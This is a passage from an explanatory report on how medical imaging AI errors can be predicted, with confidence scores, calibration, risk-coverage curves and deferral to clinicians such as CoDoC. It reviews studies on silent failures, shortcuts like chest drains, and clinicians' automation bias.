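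Other hospitals could use a random sample to measure what share of a model's errors clinicians anticipate. Before running the model, clinicians would mark every case on which they expected it to fail, and afterwards they would count how many of its errors they had marked. The developer's program made about 52 errors on the 250 random X-rays in the Challenge Dataset, enough to estimate the share that radiologists had anticipated, give or take about 14 percentage points.

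## Predicting errors from the model's own signals

Clinicians who can list the kinds of case a model tends to get wrong still can't say which individual images it will misdiagnose, so researchers have tried to calculate a warning for each image from the model itself. A confidence score is meant to rank a model's answers by how likely they are to be right, so that a clinician can double-check the ones with the lowest scores. A program can show her the score before the model's answer, which lets it warn her without showing her a diagnosis that might mislead her. A wrong answer with a high score is called a silent failure because nothing warns her about it.

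The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own diagnosis. In two large comparisons on medical images, more elaborate scores did not reliably predict errors better. All of these scores can miss errors caused by a shortcut, because a shortcut can produce a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

### Five ways to calculate a confidence score

A network that chooses among several diagnoses first calculates a raw score z for each one. The softmax function turns these raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

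p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The confidence score is the probability a network gives to the diagnosis it chose. For example, raw scores of 2 for a mole, 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a keratosis give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the confidence is 0.67. The score tends to be low when an image has features of two diagnoses, so it can catch errors on ambiguous images. But it can miss errors when a network relies on a misleading feature. If a network uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, it may give "healthy" a probability of 97% for a patient who has a collapsed lung but no drain, as it does for healthy people.

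An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually on the same images but from different random starting weights. The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities, so disagreement lowers the confidence. If three networks put the probability of melanoma at 95%, 90% and 25%, the average is 70%. Another common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ p_c log p_c, which is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability and highest when all diagnoses are equally likely. Ensembles can catch errors on unusual images, where the training data do not determine the answer and each network's prediction depends partly on its starting weights. An ensemble does not help if all its networks have learned the same shortcut, because they will then give the same wrong answer.

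Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. It runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and averages the results. The average is uncertain when the diagnosis depends on only a few units. If many units respond to the drain, the network's output will hardly change between runs, and the shortcut will again produce a confident error.

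Some scores measure distance from the training data. Like the clustering method for finding hidden subgroups, TrustScore treats a network's internal numbers as coordinates. It calculates

TrustScore = distance to the nearest training image with any other diagnosis / distance to the nearest training image with the predicted diagnosis

When a network diagnoses a mole, the score is 3 if the nearest image of a mole is 2 units away and the nearest image of anything else is 6 units away. A related method, DUQ, uses the distance to the centre of each diagnostic class, which can reveal an image unlike anything in the training data. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), distance-based methods find stark outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how an image was taken. They can also miss a collapsed lung without a drain,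 because a network that relies on drains to recognise collapsed lungs may place it close to the healthy lungs.

Finally, a second network can learn to predict the first one's errors. ConfidNet uses images with known diagnoses to learn what probability the first network gives to the true diagnosis. If the first network gave "healthy" 90% and "collapsed lung" 10%, and the lung was collapsed, ConfidNet should predict 10%. For a new patient, a low prediction suggests that the first network's diagnosis may be wrong. This method could in principle catch errors caused by a shortcut, but only if the training images include enough examples of those errors. ConfidNet also relies on the first network's internal numbers, so if these reflect the drain and little else, it can't distinguish an untreated collapsed lung from a healthy one.

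Even a score that predicts errors may mostly flag cases that clinicians already doubt. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) cites a study of programs that outline structures on scans, which found that the programs were more uncertain where human observers disagreed. Such a score would add little to a radiologist's own sense of difficulty and would miss errors on images she finds easy.

### Calibration and ranking

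A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and n is the total number of answers.

A badly calibrated score can still rank answers well. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated models that give the same 10,000 answers. Model 1's confidence equals the true chance x that its answer is right, and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model 2's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1x, so it is never below 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02 for model 1 and 0.45 for model 2. Yet both models rank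 the answers in the same order, so their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUC of 0.82. This differs from the diagnostic AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate diseased from healthy cases.

A model can also be well calibrated but fail to rank its answers by how likely they are to be wrong. If it gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and reports 90% confidence in every answer, its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 100 errors. A clinician needs a good ranking to choose which answers to double-check, and good calibration to decide how much weight to give a single answer with a reported probability of 97%.

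### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a hospital withholds the model's least confident answers and has clinicians diagnose those cases. Coverage is the share of cases where the hospital still uses the model's answer, and risk is the model's error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage.

In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the model made 100 errors. If 55 of them are among the 100 least confident answers, withholding those answers leaves 45 errors in the other 900, so the risk falls from 10% to 5% at 90% coverage. Withholding 100 answers at random would leave about 90 errors and keep the risk at about 10%, while a confidence score that ranked every error below every correct answer would leave none.

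In the same example, the reader also gets the case wrong for only 40 of the model's errors. Both figures are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones on its own cases to find out whether the model's confidence or the reader's doubt better predicts the model's errors.

The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and a smaller area is better. It depends on both the model's accuracy and the confidence score. An ensemble usually has a smaller area than a single network because it makes fewer errors, even if it ranks its answers no better. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore compare scores by their AUC, which measures only how well they rank the answers. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve because silent failures depend on the model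 and the confidence score together. This area suits a hospital that is choosing a system, while the AUC suits one that already has a model and wants to know which of its answers to trust.

### Nine confidence scores on six image collections

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images. Besides the plain class probability and the methods described above, they included DOCTOR, which uses the sum of the squared probabilities, and two methods (Laplace and SWAG) that estimate how much a network's weights could plausibly vary. The table shows how well the standard network performed each task.

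| Collection | Task | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Nine types of colon tissue | 84% accuracy |
| TissueMNIST | Eight types of kidney cell | 66% accuracy |
| OrganAMNIST | Eleven organs on CT scans | 90% accuracy |
| BUSI | Normal, benign or malignant breast ultrasound | 74% accuracy |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays | AUC 0.87 |
| EyePACS | Sight-threatening diabetic eye disease | AUC 0.90 |

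The researchers repeated the training five times for each method. They trained every network with dropout, even if its confidence score didn't require it, so that differences in training could not be mistaken for differences between scores.

No method consistently beat the plain class probability across the six collections. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with two other network designs, leaving out the three methods that took the most computation to train. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on all six collections, which is a good reason to use them, but they were not consistently better at ranking their answers by how likely they were to be correct. TrustScore did much worse on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's internal numbers separated the diagnoses less clearly.

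Bernhardt and colleagues report that the plain probability helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones, with AUCs above 0.75 on every collection. But on most collections, the scores still missed a large share of errors, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the right answers.

With an AUC of 0.75, the 100 least confident answers in the invented example would contain only about 32 of the 100 errors, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The error rate in the other 900 cases would then be 7.6%. Lowering it to 5% would require catching 55 errors, which would take an AUC of about 0.89.

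The benchmark has several weaknesses. Three of the collections contain images of only 28 by 28 pixels, and the ultrasound test set has about 156 images, of which the standard network misclassified only about 40. The researchers could not get DUQ to classify ultrasound and retinal images accurately, so its results on those images are not a fair test. They also drew most test images from the same sources as the training images, which is an easier test than a hospital faces when it buys a model trained elsewhere.

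### Silent failures when the images change

Bungert and colleagues tested confidence scores on images that differed from the training data. They blurred, brightened or otherwise corrupted images, took others from hospitals or laboratory batches not used in training, and left certain kinds of lesion out of the training data. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for the plain class probability, as a percentage.

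| Images | No change | Corrupted | New hospital or batch | New kinds of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | | 12.1 |

The largest change was for skin lesions. Averaged over all levels of coverage, about half of the answers on the new kinds of lesion were wrong, compared with one in 200 on familiar kinds, so ranking the answers by confidence did not protect against these errors.

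Dropout with averaged probabilities was the best method overall, but only slightly. It improved on the plain probability in eight of the 13 comparisons, usually by less than one percentage point, and did worse in one. In the other four, all on skin lesions, the results are identical to three digits, so dropout seems to have had no effect on the skin-lesion network. No method was reliable everywhere. One method did best when the new skin images came from a New York cancer centre but poorly when they came from a hospital in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout improved results for brightened images but worsened them for darkened ones.

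Bungert and colleagues also examined individual silent failures. Some malignant lesions from the New York centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. The network placed them among the benign lesions and diagnosed them as benign with high confidence. A measure of distance from the training data could easily have missed these errors, because the lesions closely resembled benign lesions in that data.

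Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) also found that confidence scores are only modestly useful at new hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, they trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured confidence as the distance between a network's raw score for a finding and the threshold for reporting that finding.

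When the networks reported a finding, they were wrong 47% to 66% of the time. The confidence score distinguished the wrong reports from the right ones with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. It was better at identifying missed findings (AUC 0.70 to 0.84). Some of the apparent errors at the training hospital may be mistakes in the labels, which a program extracted from written reports. But the labels from Hanoi were the consensus of five radiologists, and the AUC for wrong reports was still only 0.69 for the better network. Keeping the more confident half of that network's reports reduced the share of wrong ones from 57% to 42%.

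A threshold set at one hospital can also be unsuitable at another. At Stanford, the same network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to 1%, although its AUC remained above 0.82. It still ranked the X-rays well, but nearly all those with edema scored below the old threshold. A confidence score that measures distance from that threshold may therefore be misleading.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could reveal errors that the confidence score missed. They calculated

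enrichment = share of the highlighting inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If a network relies on something outside the chest, such as a letter in the corner of the X-ray, this number should be low. It would not reveal reliance on a chest drain, which lies inside the chest. Adding the number to the confidence score never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01. For one network, the maps were slightly more concentrated for wrong reports at the training hospital, but for right reports in Hanoi. A warning rule based on the first hospital therefore made error detection worse at the second.

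### Confident errors on patients without a drain

These averages don't show how well a confidence score works in a hidden subgroup. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, examined this with five datasets. One contained 156,848 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can use the tube as a shortcut, as it can for a collapsed lung.

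The researchers divided the X-rays into four groups by whether the patient had an effusion and whether there was a support device. As they withheld more of the least confident answers, average accuracy rose. In the group where the network did worst, accuracy rose slightly at some levels of coverage and fell at others. This group contained a disproportionate number of confident errors. Its accuracy would have been higher if the researchers had withheld the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group. Dropout gave similar results.

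Withholding answers can lower accuracy, as the invented network A shows. It detected only 100 of the 200 collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Some of those detections were probably borderline, because a drain would have raised the patients' scores. If the hospital withholds 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, 60 right and 80 wrong remain, and accuracy falls from 50% to 43%.

Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group. When networks were trained this way, withholding their uncertain answers improved accuracy in all the groups. But the method requires group labels in the training data, so it can only correct for shortcuts that are already known.

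### Signals from inside a segmentation network

Most confidence scores use only a network's final output. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, looked for signs of failure in a network's intermediate calculations. Their networks outline tumours on scans, a task called segmentation, rather than diagnose cancer. An outline counts as a failure if it overlaps too little with the reference outline.

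The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the intermediate numbers h for each patch of a scan as a longer list z:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Another set of weights reconstructs h from z. Training adjusts all the weights so that a few non-zero entries in z are enough for a good reconstruction. Each entry then tends to respond to one pattern, which the researchers call a concept. Some concepts matched a region of the prostate or a tumour, and two radiologists agreed with all the labels the researchers showed them.

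When the segmentation failed, fewer concepts were active and their values were lower. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on prostate scans from three Dutch centres to predict failures from the concepts. On 158 prostate scans from another collection, it distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.74, while four scores based on the network's output had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.53.

The comparison probably exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The classifier was trained on examples of failure, while the other scores needed no training, and Ma and colleagues did not test ensembles or dropout. One of the four scores, the maximum probability, had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which would happen if it were the same for every scan. That is plausible for a maximum over thousands of pixels. The method also needs new autoencoders for each type of cancer.

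Using weak tumour concepts to predict errors may not work as well for diagnosis. They suggest an error when a network has outlined a tumour, but they are also expected in a healthy patient, so they might not distinguish a missed cancer from a correct "healthy" result. Segmentation has a similar problem when a network draws no outline. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which averages uncertainty over the outlined area of each organ, classes organs that the network missed entirely as undetectable failures because there is no area to average over.

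### Confidence stated in words

A hospital can ask a multimodal model how confident it is without needing access to the model's internal numbers. The stated confidence is often too high, including in the radiologists' benchmark RadLE 2.0. In *Just how sure are you*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tried to improve it by further training two small models on multiple-choice questions about medical images.

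Each model first answered every training question ten times. Training then penalised the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the share of answers it got right, so a model that was right seven times should state 70%. The researchers also repeated the questions with a black image, with different wrong options, or with both. Each version had its own target, so a model that could no longer answer correctly without the image had to learn to state a lower confidence. This addresses the shortcut of answering from the wording alone, which the researchers knew about in advance.

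The table shows the results for one of the models, MedGemma. Only the first benchmark supplied training questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy after training | AUC before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 81% | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.45 → 0.10 |
| MedXpertQA | 23% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.66 → 0.18 |

On the first benchmark, the ranking improved greatly although calibration became slightly worse. Calibration improved greatly on MedXpertQA, but the ranking stayed at chance. The model learned to state lower confidence on these hard questions, but not to distinguish the 23% it got right from the 77% it got wrong. A clinician could therefore better estimate how often the model fails on such questions, but not tell which answers are wrong. The two models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

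### Uncertainty scores for mammograms

In breast screening, AI has missed cancers both with and without signaling uncertainty. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of more than 40,000 exams, in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues proposed letting a model decide alone only when it is confident. They tested eight measures of uncertainty, according to HealthDay (2025). The model's AUC was higher on exams it classified with certainty than on the rest, AJMC reports.

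Healthcare in Europe describes an exam in which the model would have wrongly decided not to recall a woman, but its uncertainty was 0.98, high enough to send the exam to radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a silent failure. The model would not have recalled a 52-year-old woman with calcifications from an early cancer, and its uncertainty was only 0.57, which counted as certain. One of the two radiologists who read her mammogram also found nothing wrong, while the other considered it suspicious.

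A newer system divides the model's answers into three zones. Radiologists can rely on a positive answer in one zone and a negative answer in another. In the third, the system advises them to use their own judgement. Manisha Bahl, a radiologist at Harvard Medical School, and her colleagues presented it at the 2026 conference of the Radiological Society of North America. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an average sensitivity of 95% with the system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI, although the article's summary gives 93% for the new system. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

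These results are preliminary. Hall does not give the number of radiologists or exams, or explain how the system calculates uncertainty. When radiologists worked without AI, only 66.4% of their negative assessments were correct. Together with their sensitivity, this figure implies that roughly half of the exams contained a cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in Hovda's Norwegian screening data. Bahl says the system needs testing in larger studies and in more diverse screening populations.

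The sensitivities also depend on how radiologists respond when the system withholds its advice. Hall reports neither how many of the model's errors fell in the uncertain zone nor how many of its correct answers did, and readers would need both numbers to judge the uncertainty score itself.

Few clinicians can use uncertainty scores yet. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, writes that methods for measuring uncertainty are not yet widely implemented in approved or deployed AI systems, which often provide only a simple confidence score. Before relying on that score, a hospital could run the model on its own cases with known diagnoses and count how many of the model's errors have low scores.

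## Deciding which cases the model leaves to the clinician

The simplest way to use a diagnostic model is to show the clinician every answer and rely on her to reject the wrong ones, but in experiments clinicians reject too few. The alternative is deferral, in which a rule determines case by case whether to use the model's answer or the clinician's. Nobody then has to anticipate the model's errors, but the hospital needs to know which cases its clinicians diagnose better than the model does.

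### Whether clinicians reject wrong advice

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. They opened each X-ray before the advice appeared, and could then accept, modify or reject it. For each physician, the assistant gave the right diagnosis on six X-rays and a wrong one on two, chosen at random. To explain its advice, the assistant showed some physicians a box around the suspicious area (a local explanation) and others a typical X-ray of the suggested disease (a global explanation).

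| Physicians' accuracy | Box | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difficulty of the cases can't explain this gap, because each X-ray came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. For an X-ray showing a broken rib, 87 of 161 physicians diagnosed the break when the assistant pointed it out, but only 8 of 58 did when it suggested a lung nodule instead. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm.

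The physicians did not seem to hesitate over wrong advice, spending about 22 seconds on it and 21 seconds on right advice. Boxes made them adopt the advice faster whether it was right or wrong. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, warned RSNA's readers about relying too much on the computer. When the advice was wrong, the physicians were slightly less accurate with boxes, but that difference could easily be chance.

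The assistant also displayed a confidence between 65% and 94%. The researchers had drawn this number at random, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but it still influenced the physicians. When the advice was right, boxes worked better than typical X-rays for radiologists only if the displayed confidence was low, and for other physicians only if it was high. A box shown with high confidence may have easily swayed the other physicians, while radiologists may have distrusted a comparison with another patient's X-ray when the confidence was low.

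Other experiments give mixed results on whether explanations help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those given explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the difference must come from the healthy ones, where the figures imply a specificity of about 77% with explanations and 68% without. But the 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

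Part of the disagreement may be about which errors an explanation can expose. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists who used AI to determine how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation helped them check individual lesions and notice errors there, but it didn't help them judge how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. Similarly, a radiologist can easily reject a box around healthy lung but will find it harder to reject a wrong diagnosis when the box surrounds a real shadow, because the explanation looks right.

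### Experience and skill

An experiment with 140 radiologists gives little support for the idea that the most experienced radiologists recognise model errors that others miss. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without a model's estimates. Some became more accurate with the model and others less accurate, but years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would improve.

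Radiologists' skill was no better at predicting who would benefit from the model. Those who made large errors unaided seemed to benefit most when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the association was no longer significant when the researchers used separate cases. A radiologist who is unlucky on a few cases will probably do better on them the second time, with or without AI, and the improvement then looks like a benefit of the AI.

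The size of the model's error mattered more. The radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 percentage points on average when the model's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, and got worse by 17 points when it was off by more than 80. They evidently disregarded most of the model's error when it was very large, which is more encouraging than the 25% accuracy in Yi's experiment. But they saw only a number for each finding, which may be less persuasive than a diagnosis with a box marking it on the image.

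*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports mixed evidence from mammography on whether experience protects readers from the AI's errors. In one reader study, trainees' accuracy dropped from about 80% when the AI was right to 20% when it was wrong, and less experienced readers were generally more likely to accept its suggestions. But when the AI wrongly played down a finding that the reader had seen, experts were as easily misled as other readers.

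If clinicians could reliably recognise a model's errors, a clinician and a model together should do better than either alone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis of work with language models in which the combination did not reliably outperform the better of the two.

### When handing over a case pays

Suppose that for a certain kind of case the model is right with probability m and the clinician with probability h. If the hospital uses the model's answer, the expected number of errors per case is 1 − m. If it hands the case over, the expected number is 1 − h, but it also uses up the clinician's time. Let c be the cost of that time, expressed in errors. A value of 0.02 means that the hospital would accept two more errors to save its clinicians from reading 100 cases. Handing over is better if

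(1 − h) + c < 1 − m

which is the same as

h − c > m

A low m alone is not a good reason to hand over a case, because the clinician may be even less likely to diagnose it correctly. An invented example with 1,000 cases and a cost of 0.02 illustrates this.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right (m) | Clinician right (h) | h − c | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 60% | 50% | 48% | Model |
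| Medium | 200 | 85% | 95% | 93% | Clinician |
| High | 700 | 97% | 96% | 94% | Model |

The model would make 91 errors if it diagnosed every case, and the clinician would make 88. Giving the clinician the 100 cases where the model's confidence is lowest would result in 101 errors, more than either would make alone. Giving the clinician the 200 medium-confidence cases, and leaving the lowest-confidence cases to the model, would reduce the total to 71.

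This can happen when the least certain images are inherently hard to read, or when the disease shows mainly in fine detail that clinicians don't use. The least certain cases may still need attention, because with error rates of 40% and 50%, neither answer is good enough. The patient may need a biopsy or another scan, which the rule doesn't include as an option.

A threshold on the model's confidence gives the same result as the rule only if clinicians are equally accurate at every level of that confidence. Otherwise, the hospital has to estimate h as well as m. It could ask clinicians where they expect to do better than the model, or check old records to see where they did.

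### How CoDoC learns from old records

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a program that learns when to hand a case over to the clinician. Nobody has to anticipate the diagnostic model's errors, but the hospital needs past cases that each include the model's score, the clinician's diagnosis, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. CoDoC doesn't process the image or change the diagnostic model, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

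CoDoC weighs sensitivity against specificity, because missing a cancer and recalling a healthy woman are different mistakes. It maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the hospital chooses. For each score z, CoDoC estimates whether handing over the cases with that score would raise this total. If z is below the model's threshold, the model would call all these women healthy. Handing them over helps whenever the clinician recalls a woman with cancer and does harm whenever she recalls a healthy one, so the gain is

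λ × P(z, recalled | cancer) − (1 − λ) × P(z, recalled | healthy)

where P(z, recalled | cancer) is the share of women with cancer who have a score near z and whom the clinician recalls. If z is above the threshold, the model would recall them all, and the gain is

(1 − λ) × P(z, not recalled | healthy) − λ × P(z, not recalled | cancer)

CoDoC hands over the cases wherever the gain is positive.

Suppose the records cover 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without. Ten of the women with cancer and 300 of the healthy women scored just below the threshold, and clinicians recalled six of the former and 30 of the latter. Handing over these cases would raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points (6/200) and lower specificity by 0.3 points (30/10,000), which is clearly worthwhile if the two are weighted equally. The lowest scorers include 5,000 healthy women, of whom clinicians recalled 200, and one woman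 with cancer, whom they missed. Handing over these cases would lower specificity by 2 points without raising sensitivity.

Cancers are rare in screening records, so a single one could determine whether a whole range of scores is left to the clinician. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing, which spreads each past case's influence over neighbouring scores. An older method tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that works best on the records, but several pairs often work equally well on those records and then perform differently on new patients. In Dvijotham's tests, the two methods gave nearly identical results when there were plenty of records, but CoDoC did better on an American collection with only 26 cancers to learn from.

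### CoDoC's results in breast screening

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers had CoDoC hand over cases either to the first reader alone or to this full procedure. They tried one setting that favoured sensitivity and another that favoured specificity.

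| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Full procedure | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with full procedure, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with full procedure, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

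The last row is the most impressive, because CoDoC did slightly better than the full procedure on both measures while reducing human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the rounded figures in the table work out to about 20%.

The other rows show trade-offs. Compared with the model alone, the setting in the fourth row would find about 32 more of the 414 cancers but would also recall about 530 more healthy women. The researchers accept this loss of specificity because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous, since the full procedure recalls only about four in 100 healthy women. They also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than the full procedure, at 15% of one reader's workload. At that setting, it would find about 13 fewer cancers than the full procedure and raise about 100 fewer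 false alarms.

In the American collection with few cancers, CoDoC worked with a model from a different developer. CoDoC's specificity was 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for radiologists and 70.0% for the model. With CoDoC, radiologists had to read only about half of the exams. CoDoC and the radiologists had the same sensitivity (96.7%), but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so each missed one.

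The British results also show that CoDoC can partly compensate for a weakness in the model that nobody has specified in advance. The model's specificity was much worse than the reader's for women over 70. CoDoC passed more of these women's exams to the reader, although it had no information about age. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the reader alone still did better in this group.

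### Errors that a score can't separate

CoDoC treats all cases with the same score alike, so it usually can't catch failures that don't show in the model's confidence score. If a model gives the same very low score to healthy people and to patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain, CoDoC can only hand all of them over to the clinician or none.

A test with chest X-rays from Bangladesh shows this limit. The researchers combined CoDoC with five commercial programs that decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. For three of the programs, CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points at about the same sensitivity, but a radiologist had to read roughly one X-ray in three or four. CoDoC did not improve the results of the two most accurate programs.

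To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two programs, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage. It could learn from the test cases themselves and leave cases in up to ten separate score ranges to the clinician. Even then, it hardly improved on the programs alone. Dvijotham and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI do not always complement each other. But the result shows only that the cases on which radiologists would have done better could not be identified from the score. There may still have been such cases, mixed in with others that had the same scores.

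Disagreement between the clinician and the AI can serve as the signal instead. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation with more than 280,000 mammography exams in which the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first. A second person read only the remaining exams, so second readings fell by up to 87%. This approach catches a confident error when the first reader disagrees with the AI, but not when both are wrong, and someone still has to read every exam. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) tries to predict disagreement in advance. In a chest X-ray tool already in use, radiologists and the AI disagreed 6.5% of the time, and the method was expected to reduce clinicians' work by a modest 4.8%. It still predicted disagreement too often where there was none.

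Deferral by score has also been used with real patients. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a prospective screening study in which radiologists did not read the exams that AI classified as low risk, about two-thirds of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been found because radiologists recalled women more readily, rather than because the work was better divided between them and the AI.

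CoDoC has weaker support because its tests reused old diagnoses. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop it, describes the settings as "hypothetical". The calculations assume that a clinician who receives a case from the model will make the same diagnosis she made without it.

### What happens when clinicians know that the model has withheld an answer

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Most were physicians, and about a quarter were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath that can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or any combination of these. For each patient,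 they estimated how likely each cause was and chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

At least four physicians had reviewed the records of each of the 45 patients to set the reference standard. A model trained on chest X-rays and clinical data had scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes, producing 135 scores.

Each participant assessed nine patients, the first three without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of two groups for the other six. One group, of 125, saw all of the model's scores. The other, of 134, saw most of them, but for some causes saw only the message "the model defers to you". Before continuing, this second group had to confirm that the message didn't mean the model had rated the cause unlikely, and that they should make their own assessment. The researchers withheld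 at least one score from this group for three of the six patients.

The researchers chose which 28 scores to withhold by comparing the model's predictions with the known diagnoses, not by using a confidence score. They included some correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate an imperfect method. The paper says they withheld every wrong prediction, but its appendix gives an accuracy of 91% for the remaining 107, so a few wrong ones must have been left in. Even so, no existing confidence score comes close to separating right predictions from wrong ones this well. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond when withholding works almost perfectly.

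The table compares treatment decisions for those 28 combinations of patient and cause.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, if the patient did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, if the patient had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the scores were wrong, clinicians treated more patients who did not have the condition and failed to treat more who did. Withholding the scores returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI, presumably because clinicians no longer saw the false alarms. But missed treatment stayed 11 points higher than without AI.

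Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. Or the scores that remained visible may have drawn their attention. If the model reports that heart failure is likely and withholds its score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may stop looking for a second cause. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The second would matter less for a model that gives only one answer per patient, since there would be no other scores to see.

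Missed treatment may also be the worse error here, because delaying antibiotics for a severe infection can be more dangerous than giving them unnecessarily. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see that it had partly recovered, from 50% to 55%, and overlook this.

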